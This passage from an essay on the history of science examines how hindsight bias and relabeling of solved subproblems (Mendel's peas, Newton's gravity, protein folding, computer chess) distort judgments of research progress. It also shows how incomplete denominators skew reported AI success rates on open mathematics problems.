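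Ngo answered that he wasn't using the mature theories. As he understood it, the big insights came first, and turning them into theories took months or years, or decades in Darwin's case. Shimi replied that he saw a risk of hindsight bias here, because an insight that seems clean and powerful to someone who knows the full theory may have been less compelling when someone first had it.

Ngo's answer establishes only that the insight came before the theory. Shimi's objection is about how the insight looked in the years between, so answering it requires evidence from those years. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace's papers on natural selection were read at the Linnean Society of London in July 1858. The following May, the society's president, Thomas Bell, said that the year had brought no striking discovery that revolutionizes a science. The biologist T. H. Huxley recalled that when he encountered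 Darwin's central idea, he thought how stupid he had been not to think of it himself. That favors Ngo, but Huxley published the memory in 1887, and the people Fischhoff and Beyth studied misremembered their own expectations within months. Einstein's case looks better for Ngo, because Max Planck, a leading physicist, took up special relativity within months of the 1905 paper.

A handful of reactions isn't enough to show what usually happens, and Shimi called his claim an empirical one that somebody should explore. Studying only successes wouldn't be enough either. The vortex theory of atoms failed, yet it easily passed Ngo's test, since the idea that atoms are knots in the ether would have been an enormous insight if true. Ngo treats a compelling insight as something a solution should have, so a compelling failure doesn't refute him. But a funder can't conclude that an idea will work from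 its appeal.

Shimi and Ngo ended up closer to agreement than they began. Shimi worried that researchers who applied the test early would abandon "productive mistakes", meaning wrong ideas that lead somewhere useful. Ngo liked the objection, and said he would be happy if his post merely got people to distinguish between claiming to have a big enough insight and admitting that a direction is the best they've got. Eric Drexler, who also works on AI safety, doubted that the history of scientific insight was relevant at all. He regards alignment as engineering, and argued that engineers achieved spaceflight by improving and combining many components, without any special insight.

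### How GPT-2 looked in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with samples of its writing. The most famous was a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The story was unusually fluent for the time, but it gave the unicorns four horns, and OpenAI needed ten tries to produce it.

One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that nobody could tell at the time whether such stories were a first step toward general intelligence or a random amusement that would soon be forgotten. The commenter remembered that many academics disliked GPT-2, and that a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing power, went almost unnoticed when it came out.

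This commenter also knew the outcome when recalling the period. But hindsight bias usually makes people remember the past as more predictable than it was, and this commenter remembers it as less predictable. Writing from the period also indicates that the question was open. In February 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that GPT-2 was a step toward general intelligence. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that its failures showed how little it understood and that the field should consider other approaches. Alexander's view has held up better, so it would be an overstatement to say that nobody could have seen GPT-2's promise. But someone choosing a research direction in early 2020 would still have had to decide whom to believe.

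Wentworth suggested that researchers ask in advance whether a piece of work is general enough to remain relevant once somebody has solved the rest of the problem. The commenter thought the equivalent question for GPT-2 was whether the method would keep improving with scale or give way to a truly general algorithm. That was the right question to ask in 2019, but its answer was also unsettled then.

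The commenter thinks interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is in a similar position today and could either work very well or be a dead end. Wentworth mostly agreed, and said the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seems to have. He was much harsher about four other lines of work that the commenter considered promising, including research on how networks generalize and on how people can supervise more capable AI. He called them, as practiced, "basically useless" for aligning AI much smarter than humans, but then made an exception for one approach to generalization. His verdict will look as shortsighted as the early dismissals of GPT-2 if one of the others eventually works, and obvious if they all fail.

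## How a solved subproblem comes to be called the real problem

Knowing the outcome can also change what people think the problem was. Once somebody has solved one part of a hard problem, people can easily describe the whole effort as an attempt to solve that part. They can then list a stalled program as a success without lying.

A table with three columns can test for this relabeling. The first column contains the problem as researchers stated it before the solution, taken from a document of the time. The second contains the problem as textbooks, press releases or prize citations state it now. The third lists whatever the second statement has lost. For vortex atoms, the first column would read "find out what atoms are", the second would read "classify knots", and the main entry in the third would be the question of what atoms are.

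The first column is the hard one to fill in because researchers who share a problem often describe it differently. A critic can find relabeling almost anywhere by picking the most ambitious description, and a defender can make it disappear by picking the most modest. It helps to use the reason people gave at the time for caring about the problem, and to choose the wording before looking at what they eventually solved.

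| Case | The problem before | The problem after | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel's peas | Find a law for how hybrids form and develop, as a step toward understanding the history of species | Find the laws of heredity | Whether hybrids can become new species |
| Newton's gravity | Explain what makes planets circle the sun and objects fall | Find the law that the attraction obeys | What causes the attraction |
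| Protein folding | Explain why a chain folds into its particular shape and how it gets there so fast, and predict the shape | Predict the shape | The explanation and the route |

Historians still argue about the first row.

### What was Mendel looking for?

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno), spent eight years crossing varieties of garden pea and published the results in 1866. When he crossed purple-flowered plants with white-flowered ones, all the offspring had purple flowers. When those offspring fertilized themselves, about a quarter of the next generation had white flowers. Mendel explained this by supposing that each egg or pollen cell of a hybrid carries only one of the two alternatives, purple or white, and that these cells meet at random.

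In the popular story, Mendel was looking for the laws of heredity and found them, but nobody understood him until three botanists rediscovered his work in 1900. Kampourakis (2024), in *Teaching school genetics in the 2020s*, quotes a prize-winning author who describes Mendel's garden as the place where the gene "is discovered and then quickly forgotten".

Brannigan (1979), in *The Reification of Mendel*, argued that Mendel was asking a different question, and placed him among the hybridists, botanists who crossed plants partly to learn whether hybrids could become new species. The historian Robert Olby reached a similar conclusion the same year and restated it in *Mendel, Mendelism and Genetics* (1997).

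Their best evidence is the 1866 paper itself. Mendel gave his aim as finding "a generally valid law for the formation and development of hybrids", and said the question mattered for the evolutionary history of living things. His peas kept reverting to the parental forms, but he contrasted them with hybrids that other botanists had reported to breed true. He said these hybrids "attain the status of new species". He ended by discussing experiments in which hybridists had turned one species into another by repeated crossing. According to Brannigan, he never stated that the law he had found in peas governed inheritance in general.

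Mendel's notation also suggests that he didn't have the modern idea of a gene. A geneticist writes the three types of second-generation plant as AA, Aa and aa, because every plant has two copies of the gene, but Mendel wrote A, Aa and a. Olby infers from this that Mendel did not think of hereditary elements as coming in pairs. Müller-Wille (2018), in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity*, reports that historians now broadly agree that Mendel didn't hold the later view of genes as particles and didn't formulate his laws the way textbooks do.

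If Mendel's question was about hybrids, somebody must have changed it later, and Brannigan traces the change to two disputes. In April 1900 the German botanist Carl Correns received a paper by Hugo de Vries announcing results that Correns had also reached. By the following evening Correns had written up his own version and called the finding Mendel's law, which meant that neither he nor de Vries had been first. In England, William Bateson was arguing that evolution proceeds by jumps, against rivals who thought it proceeded by small, continuous differences. Mendel's peas were either yellow or green, so they looked like evidence for Bateson's side. Bateson (1902) wrote that the study of evolution had nearly stopped by the time people learned that Mendel had "cut a way through".

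De Vries disagreed, and told Bateson that Mendel's results were an exception to the general rule of crossing. But Bateson's reading prevailed, and editions of Mendel's paper were sometimes changed to fit it. Müller-Wille notes that the most popular English edition, which Harvard University Press kept reprinting until 1965, left out the last section, on turning one species into another.

Other scholars think this correction has gone too far. Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis, in *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* (2018), describe two local newspaper articles from 1861, when Mendel was midway through his pea experiments. The first praises him for breeding better vegetables and flowers. The second calls this praise exaggerated, since gardeners everywhere were already crossing fuchsias. Neither mentions new species.

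Van Dijk and colleagues also point to Cyrill Napp, the abbot who sent Mendel to university and built him a greenhouse. At a meeting of sheep breeders in 1837, Napp complained that the discussion had wandered from the real question, "what is inherited and how?" Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that Mendel began as a plant breeder with practical goals and grew interested in inheritance, fertilization and natural hybrids. Olby had thought it odd that Mendel's paper on heredity didn't have the word in its title. They reply that Mendel chose a broad title because the paper covers several subjects.

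The newspaper articles are good evidence that Mendel cared about crops, but they don't report what he hoped to learn from the peas. Napp asked his question six years before Mendel entered the monastery, and nobody recorded a conversation between them about it. Mendel's notes are lost, and his later work on hawkweeds fits both readings. Van Dijk and Ellis (2016), in *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics*, agree with Olby's side that he chose hawkweeds to study hybrids that breed true. But they argue that he was interested in how their reproductive cells differed from those of peas, as well as in new species.

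The popular version therefore goes beyond what anyone can document. Mendel may well have been curious about inheritance, but the aim he published was a law of hybrids, and other people later described heredity as his whole aim. Olby still regards Mendel as the founder of genetics because Mendel saw what ratios in hybrid crosses meant. De Vries had counted 3,167 yellow and 1,092 white seeds in a corn cross, a ratio of 2.9 to 1, but in 1899 he remarked only that the hybrids could reproduce both parental types.

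### What the simple peas left out

The geneticists' version of the problem may also have left out some influences on an organism's traits. Mendel spent two years checking that his varieties bred true, and he chose traits that came in two distinct forms. These choices made heredity tractable, but the Oxford zoologist Raphael Weldon, Bateson's main opponent, thought they also made the results misleading. According to Radick's *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), Weldon thought Mendel had shown what heredity looks like after an experimenter has removed almost all the ordinary sources of variability. Mendel had kept the environment and the plants' other hereditary material nearly constant, so their influence was hard to see.

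Zusi's *Mendel in the Hot Seat, 1902* reproduces a plate from Weldon's critique of Mendel that shows the seeds of commercial pea varieties arranged by color. The seeds show a range of shades between green and yellow, and the two halves of a single pea can differ in color.

Weldon died in 1906 with his book unfinished. Radick argues that if he had lived and won, biologists would know just as much about heredity, and the public would be less inclined to believe in a gene "for" each trait. No one can test this. Charlesworth (2025), in *Is Mendelism wrong?*, defends Mendel's rules and the experimental evidence for them against Radick's criticism.

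Later geneticists did explain much of the variation that Mendel's pea experiments had left out. In 1902 the statistician Udny Yule showed how several Mendelian factors acting together could produce continuous variation, and in 1918 Ronald Fisher worked out the mathematics. Human height, which varies smoothly, no longer looked like an exception. In this respect Mendel's simple traits were a useful subproblem, because researchers could extend the solution to the cases they had set aside. The extension had less influence on popular thinking. The psychiatrists who hoped to find a few influential genes for depression had a picture of heredity much closer to Mendel's simple pea traits than to Fisher's mathematics.

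### The cause of gravity

Many natural philosophers of the seventeenth century believed that one body could move another only by touching it. To explain why planets circle the sun, one had to say what pushed them, and René Descartes proposed a huge whirlpool of fine matter. Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) contained a law instead. Every two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

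where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. From this law Newton could derive the shapes of the planets' orbits and explain the tides, but he couldn't say what produced the attraction. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*, objected that without a mechanism involving contact he was appealing to an occult power.

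Newton partly agreed. In a 1693 letter, he called absurd the idea that one body could act on another at a distance with nothing in between. In the second edition of the *Principia* (1713), he wrote that he had not been able to discover the cause of gravity and would not invent one.

According to Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), finding a mechanical explanation of gravity was at first one of the most challenging problems in science for those who accepted the *Principia*, and many of them worked on it. Others rejected the theory because it had no such explanation. Scientists couldn't do without the *Principia*, but they also couldn't make it meet the old standard of mechanical explanation, so they gradually came to accept attraction as a basic property of matter. Almost all of them had done so by the middle of the eighteenth century.

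The question of why all the planets go around the sun in the same direction was dropped too. Descartes's whirlpool explained this, but Newton's law doesn't, since it would work just as well if Mars went backward. Astronomers later traced the shared direction to the rotating cloud from which the solar system formed.

In Kuhn's view, scientists who adopt a new theory also adopt a new idea of which problems are worth solving, and this change neither lowers nor raises their standards. Textbook writers then hide the change by writing as though earlier scientists had worked on today's problems. Newton did this when he credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a falling body cover a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the pattern of motion, but he hadn't been asking about forces. *How Facts & Problems Evolve when Natural Philosophies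 Change* (2020), on the history site Descartes Agonistes, warns against a similar mistake about Newton, the belief that everyone in his century was struggling with great problems that only he could solve.

Some people kept asking what causes gravity. In the 1870s Kelvin, still hoping that atoms were vortices, tried to revive an eighteenth-century theory in which streams of tiny particles push bodies together. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of space and time. Nothing pushes bodies together in his theory, so Descartes had been wrong about what form the answer must take, but the people who kept asking for a cause had been asking a sensible question. Newton solved the problem in 1687 only if the problem was to find the law, since finding the cause took another 228 years.

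### Has anyone solved protein folding?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In a 2012 review, the biophysicists Ken Dill and Justin MacCallum divided the protein-folding problem into three questions: how the physical forces in the chain determine its final shape, how the chain folds so fast, and whether a computer can predict the shape from its amino acid sequence.

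The second question goes back to Cyrus Levinthal, who pointed out in the 1960s that a protein chain can't find its folded shape by trying every possible shape. If each of 100 links had only three possible positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. Trying them all would take more than 10²⁷ years, even at ten trillion shapes a second, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

The third question has had its own contest, CASP, since 1994. Every two years, the organizers give competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet released, and score each predicted structure from 0 to 100. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold got a median score of 92.4. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, considers a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results, and he told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved". DeepMind announced a solution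 to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology.

Within days, the structural biologist Stephen Curry published a post titled "No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding", arguing that the predictions weren't yet precise enough for uses such as drug design. In 2022 four other structural biologists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Henderson, made a deeper objection in a letter to *Science*. They argued that AlphaFold had learned from a large collection of known structures, and that its success did not explain how or why proteins fold.

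Both sides had a point, because they used "protein folding" for different problems. The 2021 AlphaFold paper described structure prediction as one component of the protein-folding problem. The Nobel committee was also careful, giving Demis Hassabis and John Jumper half of the 2024 chemistry prize "for protein structure prediction". Structure prediction became "protein folding" mostly in headlines, where the phrase is shorter and sounds grander.

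In 2026 biologists can look up predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, but the predictions are less useful for proteins that have no fixed shape or switch between several. Newer systems address some of this. Microsoft's BioEmu, described in *Science* in 2025, predicts the range of shapes a protein moves among. But neither these predictions nor BioEmu's show the route by which a chain folds. Physicists have a good general answer to Levinthal, which is that most small movements toward the final shape lower the chain's energy, so it doesn't search at random. Working out the route for a given protein is still a separate problem, and it matters for diseases such as Alzheimer's, in which proteins misfold and clump together.

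### When people demote a solved problem

Relabeling can also make a success look smaller. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

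In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue could only play chess, and many people concluded that chess hadn't been a test of intelligence after all. Some named Go as a better one. An article in *The New York Times* that summer suggested that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was approaching real intelligence, and quoted an astrophysicist who thought it might take a hundred years. A program beat a Go champion nineteen years later, and critics then pointed out that it could only play Go.

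Claude Shannon, who designed one of the first chess programs on paper, predicted in 1950 that a machine that played chess well would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

Critics of small steps can never lose the argument if they decide after each problem is solved that it was only a step, and neither can defenders who decide that it was the real problem. But calling a solved problem a step isn't always a judgment made in hindsight. Complexity theorists had called VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for decades, so they weren't changing their standard when they said that the AI proofs of it left P versus NP open.

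### When a change of question is justified

People who defend these changes can reply that researchers often can't state a problem well until they have partly solved it. In 1596 Johannes Kepler asked why there were exactly six planets, and answered by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits. William Herschel found a seventh planet in 1781, so the question had a false premise and astronomers were right to drop it. Someone who judged them by whether they answered Kepler's original question would wrongly conclude that they had avoided the problem.

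This reply is right about Kepler, so the third column of the test can show only that a problem changed, not whether the change was good. To judge that, one can ask whether people announced the narrower problem before they solved it, whether they had any reason besides difficulty to drop the rest, whether the new answer does what they wanted the old one for, and whether they still describe the rest as open. In Kepler's case, people did not announce the narrower problem first, but the discovery of Uranus was such a good reason to drop his question that this hardly matters.

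| Change | Announced before the solution? | A reason other than difficulty? | Does what people wanted? | Rest still described as open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton offers a law without a cause | No, he announced it along with the law | No | For prediction, yes | Yes |
| Later physicists stop asking for a cause | No | Not at the time | For prediction, yes | Mostly no |
| Geneticists turn Mendel's question into heredity | No | No | For breeders, yes | Seldom in connection with Mendel |
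| CASP separates prediction from folding | Yes, in 1994 | Yes, biologists had uses for the shapes alone | Yes, for those uses | Yes, though often not in headlines |

Newton changed the question honestly, since he claimed a law and admitted that he didn't know the cause. His successors are harder to defend, because they stopped asking about the cause mainly because nobody could find it, and they had nothing like the discovery of a seventh planet to show that the question was a bad one. Kuhn might say that this judges them by an outsider's standard. But anyone who cites gravity as a problem physicists solved has to say which problem, and the usual answer leaves out what causes gravity, which is the problem Huygens and Leibniz cared about.

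Mendel's case is the weakest, at least if Brannigan and Olby are right about his aim. His question, whether hybrids can form new species, was a good one, and the answer turned out to be yes. Around 1930 the Swedish geneticist Arne Müntzing crossed two species of hemp-nettle and recreated a third that already grew wild. Bread wheat also arose from hybrids. Mendel's work on peas contributed enormously to a problem that other people cared about later. That is a good reason to fund curiosity-driven research, but it isn't an example of someone reaching a core problem by starting with an easier piece of it. If van Dijk and colleagues are right, the case is stronger, because Mendel also wanted to understand inheritance.

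AlphaFold is the clearest success of the three, provided it is credited with structure prediction. CASP's organizers defined the problem 26 years earlier and adopted the 0-to-100 score long before AlphaFold existed, so DeepMind couldn't adjust either to suit its program.

The decision to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence is more defensible than one might expect. Hofstadter's prediction explicitly assumed that world-class chess requires general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that this was false. He also admitted that he had changed his mind. After Kasparov lost a single game to an earlier version of the machine in 1996, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. Someone who had cited chess as proof of what machines could never do, and then dismissed it without comment in 1997, could not defend the change in this way.

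Alignment researchers can still state what problem they are trying to solve before anyone knows the outcome. The Singapore Consensus defines alignment more broadly than the behavior researchers now study, and says so openly. This is an honest narrowing, like Newton's. It would become relabeling if someone got AI systems to behave well in every test and then claimed that alignment had never meant anything more. Critics can also commit themselves in advance, as Wentworth did when he dismissed several popular lines of research. If one of them meets its own goals and he still says it missed the core problem, he may be wrong, but nobody could fairly accuse him of changing the question.

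## Attempts to sample the history of science fairly

A historian who fixes the statement of each problem in advance avoids relabeling, but still has to decide which problems to include. Philosophers, forecasters and AI companies have tried to count cases instead of choosing examples. None of them set out to test whether starting with a tractable subproblem helps, but anyone who does will need a denominator and will have many of the same difficulties getting one.

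### Dead theories

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed twelve once-successful theories that scientists now consider false. Mizrahi's *Historical Inductions* reprints the list, which includes the crystalline spheres of medieval astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off) and caloric (a supposed fluid of heat). Laudan added that for every highly successful past theory whose objects we still think exist, one could find half a dozen whose objects we don't. If most successful past theories were false, the argument goes, today's are probably false too. Philosophers call this the pessimistic induction. According to Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, some readers think Laudan meant only to show that success is poor evidence of truth.

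The pessimistic induction resembles the argument from past successes but generalizes from failures. In 2011 Seungbae Park objected that Laudan's list of abandoned theories was not a random sample, so nobody could generalize from it. Ludwig Fahrbach made a similar objection that year, adding that scientists had abandoned every theory on the list more than a century earlier, during the period that produced the first 5% of all scientific work. In 2013 Peter Vickers published a list of twenty cases that included more recent ones, such as steady state cosmology. This partly answers the complaint about age, but his list isn't a random sample either, because he looked for successful theories that turned out false. Mizrahi points out that the philosophers Vickers was criticizing claim only that success makes truth probable, which a few such cases can't refute.

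In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched Oxford's dictionaries of chemistry and physics and its companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", then used a random number generator to pick 40 of the 1,046 entries found. Mizrahi classed 32 as accepted, including the atom, the enzyme and the photon. Three were abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis), and five, such as superstrings and the multiverse, were still under debate. Allowing for the small sample, Mizrahi would probably have classed between 65% and 90% of all the entries as accepted.

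Two of the verdicts are odd. Mizrahi counts jumping genes as debated, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. Biologists also still accept epigenesis in the broad sense that an embryo's parts form gradually instead of being there from the start. Correcting both verdicts would slightly strengthen Mizrahi's case.

The choice of books is a more serious problem. Ruhmkorff had objected to an earlier sample of Mizrahi's because most of its sources were not mainly historical. A chemistry dictionary is meant to explain chemistry, so its editors may cover abandoned theories less fully than current ones. Two of the three books in the later sample are dictionaries of this kind. Mizrahi notes that they do have entries on discarded theories, including phlogiston and caloric, but this shows only that the editors kept some. A random draw cannot pick a theory that has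 no entry, so even a sample of all 1,046 entries would have the same bias as the books.

We can estimate how large that bias would have to be with the same odds calculation we used for forgotten failures. Without the debated entries, the sample has 32 live entries and 3 dead ones, or about 11 to 1. If live and dead theories were in fact equally common, the sample would have to overrepresent live ones by a factor of about 11.

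That's quite possible, partly because a theory in use can supply many of a dictionary's entries. At least five of the 32 accepted entries (polar bond, covalent bonds, valence bonds, mesomerism and molecular orbital) come from the modern account of how atoms bond. If a live theory typically gets five entries and a dead one gets one, editors need only be about twice as likely to cover a live theory as a dead one. Laudan's ratio of six dead theories to one live one would require a factor of 64, which is much harder to believe. These factors are rough because they depend on only three dead entries. The sample is still some evidence against Laudan's "half a dozen", but it leaves open whether most successful theories have died.

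Mizrahi also looked at 50 search results for "posit" and related words in physics articles and found 42 current posits, compared with the twelve items on Laudan's list. The articles were published from 1983 to 2016, so the search was unlikely to pick up posits that physicists had abandoned earlier, such as caloric.

Sampling theories exactly in proportion to the amount of scientific work done would create another problem. Fahrbach estimated that half of all scientific work had been done in the previous 15 to 20 years, so the sample would include many theories that nobody had had much time to refute. Ruhmkorff discusses an example from medicine, another study by Ioannidis, which covered 45 highly cited findings. Later and more powerful studies contradicted 16% of them and found that another 16% had effects less than half as large as first claimed. Nobody had adequately retested a further 24%.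 Of the findings that researchers had retested, 41% failed in one of these two ways. The failure rate for all 45 is just under a third if the untested findings are all sound, and 56% if they are all wrong. Ruhmkorff suggests borrowing the methods that medical statisticians use for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

### How long conjectures stay open

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used one of those methods on mathematics. In 2014 it collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that a curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, meaning that about half the conjectures are still open 117 years after they are posed.

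Conjectures that were still open in 2020 are censored. If somebody posed one in 1990, we know that solving it takes more than 30 years, but not how much more. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses this partial information. Whenever somebody solves a conjecture, the statistician takes all the conjectures known to have been open up to that age and works out what share of them remained open. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated share still open at any age. Here is the calculation for five invented conjectures:

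| Years since posed | What happened | Known to be open until then | Share that stayed open | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Somebody solved A | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 20 | The study ended with B still open | 4 | – | 80% |
| 30 | Somebody solved C | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 50 | Somebody solved D | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 80 | The study ended with E still open | 1 | – | 27% |

In symbols, the share still open at age t is

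S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every age tᵢ up to t at which somebody solved a conjecture,

where dᵢ is the number solved at that age and nᵢ is the number known to have been open until then.

By this estimate, mathematicians solve 73% of such conjectures within 50 years. Treating B as unsolved at 50 years would give 60%, but B is only 20 years old and somebody may solve it before then. Leaving out both open conjectures would give 100%. The Kaplan–Meier method counts B for its first 20 years and then drops it. This assumes that B's later prospects resemble those of the other conjectures that were still open at 20 years. The assumption fails if, for example, mathematicians now pose harder conjectures than they used to.

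A constant half-life also implies that a conjecture's chance of being resolved does not depend on its age. With a half-life of 117 years, any open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in the next year, 6% in the next ten years and 26% in the next fifty.

The Kaplan–Meier method accounts for censoring, but it can't correct for conjectures missing from the list. Bergal admits that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Very hard conjectures may also be more notable, which would make it too long. People probably remember very recent solutions better too, which matters because the rate at which mathematicians pose conjectures has probably changed. Nobody knows which of these biases is largest. The last hundred years of the curve are also based on few cases. Bergal rounds the half-life to about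 100 years in the summary, but even that may be too precise for the data.

Another bias probably pushes the estimate upward. If somebody proves a guess within a month, people usually call it a theorem and may never list it as a conjecture, so the conjectures listed on Wikipedia have mostly been open long enough to get a name.

The estimate also predates the recent advances in AI. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps an online list of Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025, or between five and six a month. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026)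 gives the number solved as 483 in early 2026. By August it had reached 565, a monthly rate more than twice as high. Some of the changes only recorded older solutions, and Bloom may have added some problems that were already solved. Still, a half-life fitted to centuries of human work is no longer a good forecast for mathematics.

Bergal hoped that the figure would help people guess how long theoretical problems in AI might take, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics. The figure estimates the overall chance of success for a given waiting time, which is P(S) in the notation used earlier for Bayes' theorem. AI Impacts did not record whether anyone began with an easier part of the problem, so researchers can't use its data to compare strategies.

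### Lists that include the failures

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An unreleased model had found each solution for about $2,000 or less. The blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that no one had reported how many problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without solving. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumor that the company had tried about 500, which would put the success rate at 2%, compared with 50% if it had tried only 20.

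In October OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried for a much larger release. It had given a model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release such results, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That group had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*.

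According to OpenAI, the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. But the model tried nearly eleven problems for each result. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each result took about 32 hours in total.

The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the 4,000. The paper contrasts the overall rate with the 45% that OpenAI had announced earlier. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse, because a success rate also depends on how hard the problems are.

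A Google DeepMind project shows in more detail how the definition of success affects the count. In December 2025 the company ran an AI agent on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's list. Software checked the answers first, and mathematicians then examined the ones that passed. Feng and colleagues report the results:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| The software judged the answer possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
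| Mathematicians judged it technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| It also answered the question that Erdős had meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| The answer also seemed to be new | 4 | 0.6% |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers addressed a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Sometimes Erdős or the website had left out a condition, but more often the agent had misread an ambiguous term. Nobody intended to substitute an easier problem, but counting these answers as solutions would have had the same effect as relabeling. A proof checker can't prevent this, because it doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the one Erdős intended.

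Nine of the 13 remaining answers were already in the literature. The agent had found some of these older solutions and apparently rediscovered others on its own. The team once counted as many as nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as they and outside experts searched further. Two of those four solve only part of a problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not the rate at which the agent proved open conjectures. The numerator includes solutions found in old papers, and the denominator includes problems that weren't really open.

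On Bloom's list, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of the 13 problems, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems their agent resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The count could also be too low, because the mathematicians examined only the 212 answers that the software had passed and may have missed correct ones among the other 488.

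All these corrections were possible because the team had kept a full record of one run on one list. Feng and colleagues criticize the usual evidence that AI is accelerating science because it includes only cases in which AI saved time. That evidence leaves out the hours people spend checking wrong answers and looking for earlier solutions.

### Who compiled the list

Even when every attempt is recorded, the choice of problems can bias the sample. Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems in 2023 for his own use and chose the most sensible reading when Erdős had been unclear. Most of the problems come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas of mathematics. The problems also vary widely in difficulty and importance. AI's success rate on them is a poor guide to how it would do on geometry, and a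 worse guide to how it would do on a problem that nobody has yet stated precisely.

Even the choice of problems within one list can affect the success rate. Another DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. The team used only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, and people may have started with the ones that were easiest to state. Its rate can't be compared directly with the earlier run's 0.6%, which also came from an older agent.

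The Erdős list also changes over time. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), it had 1,105 problems in October 2025, of which 685 were open. By August 2026 it had 1,217, of which 652 were open. Anyone who uses the current list of open problems as a denominator leaves out those solved in the meantime, which is survivorship bias in reverse. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, guards against this by recording its changes. Its compilers moved four problems solved in 2026 to a separate set without reusing their identification numbers, and recorded the removal of another problem whose answer turned out to be already in the literature.

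*Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts on open questions extracted from research papers, so its problems are ones that working researchers thought worth mentioning in print. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a list of open problems that the research group Epoch AI sorted into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. Epoch tests leading models on the problems around the time of release and records accepted solutions for each problem. Because the ranking comes first, nobody can quietly reclassify a minor problem as major after a model solves it. However, mathematicians may overrate problems in their own fields.

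Collecting announcements of success is easier, but it doesn't show how many attempts were made. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveyed papers that reported AI progress on open problems, and its table overlaps substantially with existing collections such as Bloom's. The paper treats the table as evidence about the kinds of results people report, not as a definitive count of the problems AI has solved.

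A fixed list of problems is a forward cohort, like the 101 medical papers, but an AI model's attempt at a problem is very different from a research program. Nearly every paper in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. If one such attempt fails, the problem is still a censored case, because another attempt or a better model might solve it.

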